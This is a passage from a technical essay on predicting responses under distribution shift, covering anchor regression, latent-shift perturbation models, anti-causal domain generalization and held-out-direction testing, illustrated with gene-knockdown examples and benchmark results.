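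Jalaldoust and Bareinboim limit the possibilities by assuming that a pretrained model's representation of the question encodes both who answers and what each kind of person says in a linear form. They then train a predictor against the worst target that this form allows. On a version of the coloured digits where the target reverses the relation between colour and label, the predictor was right 76 percent of the time, compared with around 10 percent for established methods. The assumption fails if people with the same values answer differently in the new panel, or if the representation misses whatever distinguishes them.

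### Describing new perturbations in terms of old ones

Laboratories can't test every combination of genes, since 100 genes form 4,950 pairs and many more triples. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) study when data on some perturbations determine the results of others. Instead of predicting one response from covariates, they predict the whole distribution of the measurements, which includes the response if it is one of the measured genes.

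Each experiment has a label a, a list of numbers that records which perturbations it applied. With three genes, the control is (0, 0, 0), a knockout of gene 1 is (1, 0, 0), and a double knockout of genes 1 and 2 is (1, 1, 0). Each cell has latent variables z, a short list of unobserved numbers, and the model is

z = z₀ + Wa

x = f(z)

Here z₀ is the cell's unperturbed state, each column of W is the latent shift caused by one perturbation, and f is the decoder, an unknown nonlinear function that maps latent variables to measurements x. The effects of perturbations add up in the latent space but need not add up in the measurements. A linear structural model with additive shifts, the setting of anchor regression, is a special case.

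Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the data identify the latent space up to a rotation or reflection. The decoder must be smooth, invertible and noiseless, the unperturbed latent variables must be Gaussian, and the analyst must know how many there are. The latent shifts in training, measured from the control, must also span the latent space. With ten latent variables, this requires at least ten perturbed experiments besides the control.

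Theorem 4.7 then states that the data determine the distribution under a new perturbation if its label minus the control's label is a linear combination of the training labels, each also minus the control's label. The proof compares any two models that fit the training data.

1. By Theorem 4.1, there is a rotation or reflection Q that turns the first model's latent variables and training shifts into the second's. The second decoder applied to Qz gives the same measurements as the first applied to z.
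2. Write the new label as a weighted sum of training labels. Latent shifts are linear in the labels, so in both models the new shift is the same weighted sum of training shifts. The second model's new shift is therefore Q times the first's.
3. After centring and scaling, the unperturbed latent variables have a standard normal distribution, which Q leaves unchanged. The second model's latent distribution under the new perturbation is thus the first's with Q applied to it.
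4. The second decoder cancels Q, so both models predict the same measurements.

An analyst with data on the control and the single knockouts of genes 1 and 2 can therefore predict the double knockout, because (1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0).

### A known latent space and an unpredictable knockout

Example 4.9 of von Kügelgen and colleagues shows a limit of the theorem. It has two latent variables, and the training data contain only the control and knockouts of genes 1 and 2. The knockouts shift the latent variables by (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. These shifts span the latent space, so it is identifiable from the data. A knockout of gene 3 shifts the variables by (1, 1), which is also in that space, but nobody can predict its effect from the training data.

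This is because the label (0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third column of W does not affect the training data, so it could be anything. A shift of (1, 1) would fit the data and make the third knockout look exactly like the double knockout of genes 1 and 2. A shift of (−5, 0) would fit equally well and give the third knockout five times the effect of the first, in the opposite direction.

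In the two-gene example, the biologists could know exactly how far gene 2 would move and still not know how that would affect the response. Here they know how every latent shift affects the measurements, but not which shift the third knockout causes. Measuring some cells with that knockout would show them, but the method is meant to predict without those measurements.

### Embeddings

Outside knowledge can supply information missing from the training data. Suppose each perturbation has an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, taken from the literature, other experiments or a pretrained model. If latent shifts are linear in the embeddings instead of the labels, Theorem 4.7 applies whenever the new perturbation's embedding is a combination of the training embeddings.

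In Example 4.10, the embeddings are (1, 1, 1, 1) for gene 1, (1, −1, −1, 1) for gene 2 and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2) for gene 3. The third embedding equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the model can now predict the effect of knocking out gene 3.

The embeddings imply a latent shift of (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.2). But if the true shift is still (1, 1), as in Example 4.9, the prediction is off by 0.8 in the second latent variable, nearly one standard deviation of its ordinary variation. The embedding determines a unique prediction, but the accuracy of that prediction depends on the assumption that shifts are linear in the embedding.

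The span condition can also exclude almost nothing. If each embedding has four numbers, any four training perturbations with linearly independent embeddings span the whole embedding space, so every new perturbation meets the condition, however strange its biology. More training perturbations help check whether the embedding is adequate. With 100 of them, four coefficients have to account for 100 shifts in each latent variable, and a poor fit shows that the embedding leaves out something important. A longer embedding leaves out less, but then fewer new perturbations lie in the span.

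If the decoder is linear, the method predicts every new shift as a combination of the training shifts, so the predicted shift always lies in S. Using the embedding therefore amounts to assuming that the new perturbation causes no shift outside S, and it provides no information about what such a shift would do. Unlabelled covariates can be enough to show that this assumption is false. For example, knocking down gene 2 lowers its expression. If no training experiment changed the expression of gene 2, the linear model predicts no change, but a few cells from the new experiment would show the drop.

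Additivity can fail even for combinations of known perturbations. Suppose two genes back each other up, so that suppressing either one changes nothing but suppressing both stops growth. Suppressing either gene alone gives a latent shift of zero, so the model predicts a shift of zero for the pair. No decoder can correct this prediction, because it receives the same latent variables as in the control.

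### Simulated and real gene perturbations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues fit the model by training a perturbation distribution autoencoder (PDAE). One neural network estimates each cell's latent variables, a matrix shifts them from one experiment's label to another's, and a second network generates simulated measurements from the result. Training brings the distribution of simulated cells for each experiment as close as possible to that of the real cells.

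Their simulation used the two latent variables and three knockouts of Example 4.9, this time with all three single knockouts in training. The ordinary variation had a standard deviation of 0.25. PDAE accurately predicted the distribution for one test case, the double knockout of genes 1 and 2, which has the same latent shift, (1, 1), as the single knockout of gene 3.

The other test case, the double knockout of genes 1 and 3, has a latent shift of (2, 1). PDAE predicted the correct location in the latent space, but the simulated measurements did not fully match the real ones. The nearest training experiment is centred at (1, 1), four standard deviations away, so the decoder was trained on almost no cells like these. As with Rep4Ex, the theory relies on rare latent values that a finite sample may lack, so the decoder may have to extrapolate even when the latent prediction is correct.

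PDAE's advantage over simpler methods also depended on the amount of noise. The simulation added eight measurements of pure noise to the two informative ones. With little noise, PDAE did better than a linear version, which regresses each experiment's average measurements on its label. With moderate noise the two were about equal, and with heavy noise PDAE predicted the mean no better than simple baselines did.

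The real data came from two studies that measured about 8,200 genes in each cell. The first had about 88,600 leukaemia cells and 236 perturbations, 131 of them pairs. The second had about 22,800 immune cells and 185 perturbations, 158 of them pairs. The training data included the control cells, all single perturbations and a quarter of the pairs. Another quarter of the pairs was used to choose settings, and the remaining half was used for testing. A second round swapped the roles so that every pair was in the test data once.

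On the leukaemia data, PDAE predicted the pairs better than three earlier deep learning methods, two of which also used prior biological knowledge. It did about as well as its own linear version. The pattern was similar in the immune cells, but the methods differed less, and all of them were much further from the accuracy an experimenter would get by using half of the test cells to predict the other half.

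The nonlinear model performed about as well as the linear version, which suggests that its latent space added little on these data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that noise hides any benefit. The leukaemia data have fewer than 400 cells per perturbation on average, and the immune data fewer than 130. The team also notes that earlier comparisons used a weaker baseline, which adds the effects of the two single perturbations and ignores the pairs in the training data. The linear regression is the sensible first choice of method today.

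Every test pair combined two perturbations that had each appeared alone in training. The results are therefore evidence about additivity, and they don't show how well embeddings predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no experiment has perturbed.

### A few labelled responses from the target

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to measure some responses in the new environment. Suppose that gene 2 shifts by 10 and that Var ζ is 1. The average of Y − X1 − X2 over four labelled cells from the new environment then estimates 10(α − 1) with a standard error of 0.5. Adding this average to the predictor X1 + X2 gives an expected squared error of 1.25 in that environment, whatever α is, whereas without the labels no predictor has a guaranteed finite bound on its error.

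The same four cells also estimate α with a standard error of 0.05, which extends S to include gene 2. This second step requires that the new environment shifted only the covariates. If the environment also raised the response directly, the corrected predictor still works there, but the estimate of α is wrong and will lead to errors in the next environment. Fewer labels are needed when the shift is strong. At a shift of 0.5, four cells would leave a standard error of 1 on α.

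With many covariates, a regression on a handful of labelled target cells is very noisy, so it makes sense to combine those cells with the training data. Shen and colleagues propose DRIG-A+, which replaces DRIG's single γ with a matrix so that the strength of protection can vary by direction. It chooses the matrix using many unlabelled and a few labelled samples from the target. They prove that its population test error is lower than that of OLS fitted to the labelled target samples alone.

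A few labelled target samples can also be enough to choose between rival causal explanations. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst with several candidate predictors, each stable under a different assumption about what has changed. For example, one predictor of skin cancer might use only the known causes, while another adds a symptom whose relation to the disease may have shifted. The analyst trains all the candidates on plentiful source data and uses n labelled target samples to choose among them.

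Choosing the best candidate provably works if its target error is lower than the others' by a margin of order log(number of candidates)/n, where n is the number of labelled samples, given enough source data and a limited change in the covariates. Below that margin, no method can choose reliably, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. The guarantee requires a more careful procedure than ordinary cross-validation, which may need a margin of order 1/√n. With 100 labelled samples and ignoring constants, ordinary cross-validation may need a margin of 0.1, while the more careful procedure needs 0.01.

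In the two-gene example, the candidates might be X1, which is right if α = 0, and X1 + X2, which is right if α = 1. After a shift of 10, their expected squared errors differ by about 100 whichever is right, so one or two labelled cells are enough to identify the better candidate. The shifts that cause the largest errors are also the easiest to resolve with a few labels, but those labels have to be available before the predictions are needed.

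### When the response causes the covariates

Unlabelled data from new environments show how the covariates shift, but the causal direction determines whether they also show how to predict the response. For parametric models, *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that unlabelled target data always improve prediction when the response causes the covariates, but do not when the covariates cause the response.

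Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, turn the second case into a method. A patient's stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, shapes the pressure wave that a sensor records in an artery. A different sensor or a stiffer artery changes the wave. If the environment acts only on the covariates, adding a shift that is independent of everything else, a linear predictor with weights β has an expected squared error of

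R₀(β) + β·Mₑβ

where R₀(β) is the error without any shift and Mₑ is the mean-square matrix of the shift in environment e. This is the earlier closed form with β* = 0. Since the covariates do not influence the response, moving them never changes it. The formula contains no unknown effect, in old directions or new ones.

For example, let Y have variance 1, and let X1 and X2 each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. Suppose training shifted only X1. An analyst who expects X2 to shift by up to 10 and X1 not to shift can give X2 almost no weight and guarantee an error of 0.50, without any bound C on an unknown coefficient. If both covariates may shift by 10, giving both little weight is still safe, but the prediction then uses little information about Y. The best guaranteed error is 0.98, barely below the error of 1 from always predicting the average of Y.

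Saengkyongam and colleagues add a penalty γβ·Hβ to the squared error on the labelled data. In one version, H is the covariance matrix of the environments' covariate means. In the other, which suits changes in spread, H is the average squared difference between each environment's covariance matrix and the overall average. Both can be computed from unlabelled covariates, so labels from a few environments are enough. The penalized fit minimizes the largest error over shifts whose mean-square matrix exceeds the labelled average by at most γH.

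With a large γ, this method moves weight away from directions that varied and towards those that did not. In the example, it gives X1 no weight and X2 a weight of 1/2. The error stays at 0.5 however far X1 shifts, but rises to 25.5 if X2 shifts by 10. An analyst worried about a new direction therefore has to add it to H by hand or find unlabelled environments that vary in that direction.

An experiment in the light tunnel tested the first version of the method. The task was to predict the brightness setting of one colour from six sensor readings, while the environments changed the brightness of a second colour. Over six pairs of colours, the method had lower or similar error compared with ridge regression, anchor regression and group DRO, and the gain was largest when only three of the five training environments had labels. The environment left out for testing changed the same colour as the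 others, so the experiment tests robustness to shifts in known directions.

The second version predicted changes in stroke volume for 128 surgical patients from 140 features of the pressure wave, treating each patient as an environment. It had a lower average error than ridge regression and group DRO at every number of labelled patients tested, from 20 to 127, and again the gain was largest with the fewest labels. With all the labels, the median rank correlation between predicted and true changes was about 0.8, the same as for ridge regression, so the lower error did not come merely from shrinking every prediction towards zero.

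The assumption fails if the environment also changes the response. Patients differ in age and body size, which affect stroke volume, the response. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore subtracted each patient's average from the covariates and the response. The resulting predictor tracks changes within a patient but needs separate calibration to give absolute values.

Labelled environments allow a partial check, because the response must have the same distribution in all of them if the assumption holds. Like the check for confounding, this one covers only the shifts that occurred. A covariate that influences the response but never shifted in training leaves the response's distribution the same in every environment, so the check misses it. Such an influence has to be ruled out using knowledge of the physics or physiology, as it can be for a lamp and a light sensor.

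The table lists what each assumption requires and which new shifts it covers when it is true.

| Assumption | Data needed | Directions gained |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding and no effect of the response on the covariates | Covariates and responses from any environment | Every direction in which the covariates vary |
| At most s nonzero causal coefficients | Environments with at least 2s shift directions, or s + 1 if effects do not happen to cancel | Every direction, if no vector perpendicular to S has 2s or fewer nonzero entries; none for a covariate that never moved |
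| A known causal graph with some shared mechanisms | Training data, the graph and a list of mechanisms that may change | Directions where the graph excludes either a causal effect or a hidden common cause; elsewhere a bound at best |
| Perturbations that add up in a latent space | Experiments whose shifts span the latent space | Combinations of the training perturbations |
| Latent shifts that are linear in embeddings | The same experiments and an embedding of every perturbation | Perturbations whose embeddings are combinations of training embeddings |
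| A target shift that acts only on the covariates | A few labelled responses from the target | The direction of the target's own shift |
| A response that causes the covariates and does not shift | Labels from a few environments and a list of possible shifts, which unlabelled environments can supply | Every direction on that list |

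## Testing a predictor on directions held out of training

A bound C, a causal graph or any other added assumption may be wrong. One way to check is to keep a shift direction out of training and then test the predictor on it. Holding out environments at random rarely keeps a direction out of training.

### Why a random split misses the problem

Suppose biologists have 12 experiments on the two genes. Ten shift only gene 1, and two shift gene 2 by 2 units. If they hold out three experiments at random, both of the gene 2 experiments are in the test set in one split out of 22. In the other 21, the training set includes a shift of gene 2, which reveals α.

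Suppose α = 0. If gene 2 shifted in training, an analyst can give it a weight of 0.2, the minimax weight for shifts of up to 2 units. When a test experiment then shifts gene 2 by 2 units, the excess error over Var ζ is 0.80. If gene 2 did not shift in training, OLS and anchor regression both give it a weight of 1, and the same test shift produces an excess error of 4. A random split would almost always give an estimate close to 0.80. That estimate is right if future experiments shift only genes that shifted in training, but it is far too low if they may shift others.

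Leaving out one environment at a time has the same weakness. In the earlier dataset with mean shifts of (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), leaving out either of the first two does not change S, so those rounds test only a new shift strength. Leaving out (1, 1, 0) removes a dimension from S, so that round tests a new direction. The average over the three rounds therefore mixes two tests of strength with one of direction.

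A test by direction takes a few more steps.

1. Pick a direction and remove every environment that moved it. If the held-out direction is gene 2, a double knockdown of genes 1 and 2 has to go too, because together with a knockdown of gene 1 it puts gene 2 back into S.
2. Recompute S from the remaining environments and project the held-out shift onto it. With (1, 1, 0) held out, half of the shift's squared length lies outside S.
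3. Choose γ, γ′ and C without looking at the held-out data. If that choice needs validation data, hold out a further direction for it.
4. Measure the error at several strengths, both on the held-out direction and on fresh data from the known ones.
5. Repeat with another direction held out.

### Strength and share are separate settings

The test set can mix data from known and new directions in different proportions. For a fixed predictor, the expected squared error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the two parts. Intermediate proportions therefore add no information about a single predictor, but they show the proportion at which one method's error falls below another's.

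A mixture of two shifted environments differs from a single environment with both shifts at once. Suppose a known shift and a new shift each raise the mean residual from 0 to 1. Each adds 1 to the mean squared error, and so does any mixture of the two. An environment with both shifts raises the mean residual to 2 and adds 4 to the mean squared error. If combined shifts are expected, the test needs to include them.

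In their simulation with 15 covariates, Kostin and colleagues varied the strength and direction of the test shifts separately. In one part, every test shift lay in S, and γ rose from 0 to 10. The error of OLS grew linearly, while the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor (the one that minimizes the worst-case robust risk) levelled off. In the other part, described earlier, the errors of OLS and anchor regression rose quickly as shifts in two new directions grew. Because γ was 40 and γ′ was at most 2, the new directions never contributed more than about a tenth of the total mean squared shift. A test set can therefore reveal this failure even when most of its shift lies in directions seen in training.

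### Twenty-eight genes, three covariates each

Kostin and colleagues then ran the test on real cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line. The data contain 162,751 cells and 622 genes. The team kept the 28 genes that were always active in the control cells and predicted each one from the three others most strongly correlated with it.

Each training set combined 10,691 control cells with 20 cells from the knockdown of one covariate. With three covariates per gene, this gave 84 training sets. For each, the team built test sets in which 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the cells came from knockdowns of the other two covariates, and the rest were new cells from the training knockdown. To vary strength, they ranked the cells of each knockdown by how close the suppressed gene's activity was to its control average, and used the closest 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90 percent.

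The methods compared were OLS, anchor regression, DRIG, the worst-case robust predictor and invariant causal prediction, which looks for sets of covariates whose relation to the response is the same in every environment. Anchor regression, DRIG and the worst-case robust predictor all used γ = 50. The worst-case robust predictor also had C_ker = 1 and allowed test shifts in every direction.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test set contained no unseen directions, but both did worse than OLS once the test sets included them. Their errors also rose sharply with the strength of the shift, while the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed fairly stable. The robust predictor's advantage over both methods grew with the share of unseen directions.

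Anchor regression and DRIG already had higher error than OLS when new directions made up 33 percent of the mixture. Because the error on a mixture is a weighted average, their error must have exceeded that of OLS on the new directions by more than twice the amount it fell below it on the known one.

To see why a method built for robustness would do worse than OLS, rather than just as badly, we can reproduce the pattern with two genes. Their ordinary variations each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The training shifts act on gene 1 and have a mean square of 1. Hidden confounding gives η1 a covariance of 0.5 with ζ, which has variance 1, and gene 2 has no causal effect. The test shifts are 3 units, in gene 1 for the known direction and in gene 2 for the new one.

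| Predictor | Weights on genes 1 and 2 | 0% new | 33% new | 67% new | 100% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.29, 0.86 | 1.51 | 3.45 | 5.45 | 7.39 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 50 | 1.01, 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.93 | 6.96 | 9.90 |
| Abstaining in gene 2, γ = 50 | 1.02, 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Anchor regression moves the weight on gene 1 close to its causal value of 1. Because the genes are correlated, the weight on gene 2 rises to make up for the lost information. The penalty doesn't prevent this because gene 2 never shifted in training. In this example, anchor regression performs worse than OLS when the share of new directions exceeds 17 percent.

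Abstaining is worse under some models. If gene 2 had a causal coefficient of 1, the errors at 100 percent would be 0.96 for OLS, 0.99 for anchor regression and 10.96 for abstaining. The cautious predictor's success in the K562 cells is therefore an empirical finding, and it suggests that many of the correlations between these genes don't persist when someone suppresses a covariate.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The first is its measure of strength, because selecting the cells closest to the control average also selects on their ordinary variation. If a knockdown lowers a gene by 2, a cell still at the control average has an η of about 2. With a covariance of 0.5 between η and ξ, and a variance of 1 for η, the average ξ in such cells is 1 instead of 0. The weaker test sets therefore violate the assumption that shifts are independent of the noise. Suppressing the same gene to different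 degrees would be a cleaner test. The second weakness is the choice of baselines. A predictor that ignores the covariates may also have a stable error, so it would help to know how much of the worst-case robust predictor's result came from using the covariates well and how much from hardly using them.

### Mixed results in retinal cells

Berarducci and colleagues tested their method, causal regularization, on data from the same large gene-suppression study, but used a retinal cell line, RPE1. One training environment contained 11,485 control cells, and the other contained 1,120 cells from the four merged knockdowns described earlier. They chose γ by cross-validation within the training data and tested on the 417 unseen knockdowns.

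OLS had a lower error than causal regularization in 75.3 percent of the test environments. Most of the differences were small, but causal regularization had a much lower error in a minority of cases. When the team cut both training environments to 100 cells, OLS had the lower error in only 95 of the 417 environments, or 22.8 percent. Causal regularization then gave its largest improvements where errors were extreme, including in some environments outside its robustness set.

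The authors explain the reversal by sampling error, which affects OLS more when cells are few. That is plausible, but then the gain with 100 cells may come partly from steadier estimates rather than protection against shifts. Repeating the draw would show how much the result depends on which 100 cells they used. They also don't sort the 417 environments by direction, so we can't tell whether the method failed mainly on new directions.

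On the same cell line, Yang and colleagues found that robust methods beat OLS. The table compares anchor regression and DRIG with the OLS results reported earlier. Each figure is the largest error over the 50 test knockdowns, averaged over 20 random draws.

| Knockdowns in training | OLS | Anchor regression | DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 |
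| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 |

The two results are compatible because a method can have slightly higher error than another in most environments and still have the lower maximum error. Yang and colleagues also deliberately tested on hard environments.

The contrast with the K562 experiment has two likely causes. First, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by test error, while Kostin and colleagues fixed γ at 50. Anchor regression and DRIG both reduce to OLS at γ = 1, so choosing by test error keeps them from doing much worse than OLS if the candidate settings include values near 1. Second, the RPE1 test shifts may lie largely in the training span, while the K562 test shifts were in new directions by design.

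When environments differ greatly in difficulty, it makes sense to compare methods within each environment before averaging. In the intensive care data, Londschien and colleagues found that the differences in error between databases were far larger than the reduction in error from anchor regularization.

### Why plain regression is hard to beat

Outside cell biology, too, fitting a model to pooled data often works as well as methods that look for invariant relations. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on tabular benchmarks such as hospital readmission and food stamp receipt. Boosted trees and a neural network, both trained on pooled data, averaged 77.0 and 73.3 percent accuracy in new environments. Group DRO averaged 72.3 percent, invariant risk minimization 64.9 percent, and VREx, which penalizes differences in error between environments,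 63.1 percent. Each figure is an average over five random choices of tuning parameters, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to shifts in hidden confounders. The one-covariate example supports this, since OLS did better than both anchor regression and the causal coefficient when the hidden variable itself shifted. But one proposition in their formal argument is too strong. It implies that, under such shifts, a prediction can carry no more information about the response than the covariates carry within environments. Suppose a hidden variable is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, X copies it, and Y is 1 only if X and the hidden variable are both 1. Within each environment X and Y are constant, so X carries no information about Y, but in the pooled data X predicts Y perfectly.

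Their measurements of the shifts are also unreliable. By a standard identity for mutual information, covariate shift minus the shift in X given Y must equal label shift minus concept shift (the shift in Y given X). For the readmission data, the reported estimates put one difference at −0.010 and the other at −1.964. The accuracy comparison doesn't depend on these estimates.

Dropping covariates can also hurt performance, as the same benchmarks show. Boosted trees restricted to covariates that earlier researchers had conservatively classed as causal reached 69.9 percent in new environments, compared with 77.0 percent with all covariates. The linear theory allows for both this result and the success of the cautious predictor in the K562 cells, though the two seem to conflict. Leaving out the unprotected covariates helps when new shifts change them a lot, but when they change only slightly,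 the predictor loses more from the missing information than it gains from the protection.

Large training shifts also help explain why pooled fitting succeeds. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, consider a response with one cause and one effect among the covariates. If the response noise has variance b and the noise in the effect has variance c, OLS gives the effect a weight of b/(b + c). Large disturbances of the effect are therefore enough to push OLS towards the causal weights. In their simulations, b is 1 and c runs from 1 to 3 over three environments, or from 1 to 30 over thirty. OLS on the pooled data gives the effect a weight of 0.33 with three environments and 0.06 with thirty.

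This benefit applies only to the direction that shifted in training. If the response has a second effect whose noise has variance 1 in every environment, that effect's OLS weight rises from 0.40 in the smaller dataset to 0.48 in the larger, because it has become the more reliable of the two effects. Training on the larger dataset would therefore improve results on a test that disturbs only the first effect and worsen them on a test that disturbs only the second. The paper's main assumption also excludes hidden confounding, so the paper cannot explain the benchmark results if confounding caused them.

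In other problems, causal regularization improves little on OLS. Berarducci and colleagues also looked for the causes of one sensor reading in the light tunnel, where none of the 17 covariates is an effect of that reading. In the 857 pairs of environments where cross-validation chose a positive penalty, OLS found on average 3.23 of the five direct causes and causal regularization found 3.19. The penalty mainly helped exclude non-causes, raising the share correctly left out from 64.1 to 68.1 percent.

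### What a pass establishes

In the linear model, a fixed shift v adds (v·(β* − β))² to a predictor's error. A low error on a held-out shift therefore shows only that v·(β* − β) is small. If the predictor X1 + X2 has a mean residual of at most 0.5 when gene 2 shifts by 10, α is within 0.05 of 1. The test gives no information about gene 3's coefficient.

Passing a test at low shift strength is weak evidence, even for the direction tested. If a weight is wrong by 1, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error, while a shift of 10 adds 100. A test report should therefore give the shift's strength as well as its direction.

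Passing tests in several directions supports a wider claim if the model is linear. Small mean residuals under nine independent shifts of nine covariates limit the mean residual under every combination of those shifts, although the limit loosens as the combination gets larger. Without linearity or some other assumption, the tests support claims only about the directions and strengths tried.

An analyst who changes γ or C after seeing the test result has used the held-out direction for training, so the next test needs a different held-out direction to be valid.

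### Choosing the next environment

When a test fails or a guarantee is too loose, the remedy is often to run another experiment. Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing that experiment using the model under which the current predictor performs worst. They leave the details to future work, but the linear formulas show how to make this choice.

Let r be the part of a candidate shift v that lies outside S. The true coefficients are β^S + δ, so the mean residual changes by v·(β^S − β) + r·δ. The worst δ has length C_ker and points along r with whichever sign makes the two terms add up. The largest error the shift could add is therefore

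(|v·(β^S − β)| + C_ker‖r‖)²

The analyst computes this for every feasible experiment, using the strongest shift expected in future environments, and runs the one with the highest value.

Suppose training shifted only gene 1, whose causal coefficient is 1. The fitted predictor is X1 + X2 + 0.5X3, and C_ker is 2.

| Candidate experiment | Shift v | Largest added error |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress gene 1 by 4 | (−4, 0, 0) | 0 |
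| Suppress gene 3 by 1 | (0, 0, −1) | 6.25 |
| Suppress gene 2 by 1 | (0, −1, 0) | 9 |
| Suppress genes 2 and 3 by 1 | (0, −1, −1) | 18.7 |
| Suppress gene 3 by 2 | (0, 0, −2) | 25 |

If both genes can shift equally far, gene 2 is more urgent to test than gene 3 because the predictor relies on it more. If gene 3 can shift twice as far as gene 2, gene 3 becomes the more urgent one to test. The double knockdown also has a high value, but testing it alone would determine only the sum of the two coefficients. If we don't know how an experiment shifts the covariates, a pilot that measures only the covariates is enough to estimate that shift, v.

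If a predictor already abstains outside S, shifts of equal length in new directions all have the same value, so the biologists can start with the covariate that would most improve ordinary predictions if they could trust it.

One experiment can greatly reduce the guaranteed error. In the two-gene example with γ′ = 4 and C_ker = 2, abstaining guarantees an error of 17 + Var ζ. Once α is known, the best guarantee is 0.8(1 − α)² + Var ζ, which is 7.2 + Var ζ if α is −2 and Var ζ if α is 1. With Var ζ = 1 and a shift of 2 units, measuring 25 cells is enough to estimate α with a standard error of 0.1.

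The result also changes the bound on the remaining directions. In the three-gene example, C² is 5. If gene 3's coefficient is 1.5, C_ker falls from 2 to 1.32, and the largest error from suppressing gene 2 by 1 falls from 9 to 5.4, provided the predictor still gives gene 2 a weight of 1. If the coefficient is 0, C_ker stays at 2. If it is 3, C was too small, and the biologists have to raise it before they state another guarantee.
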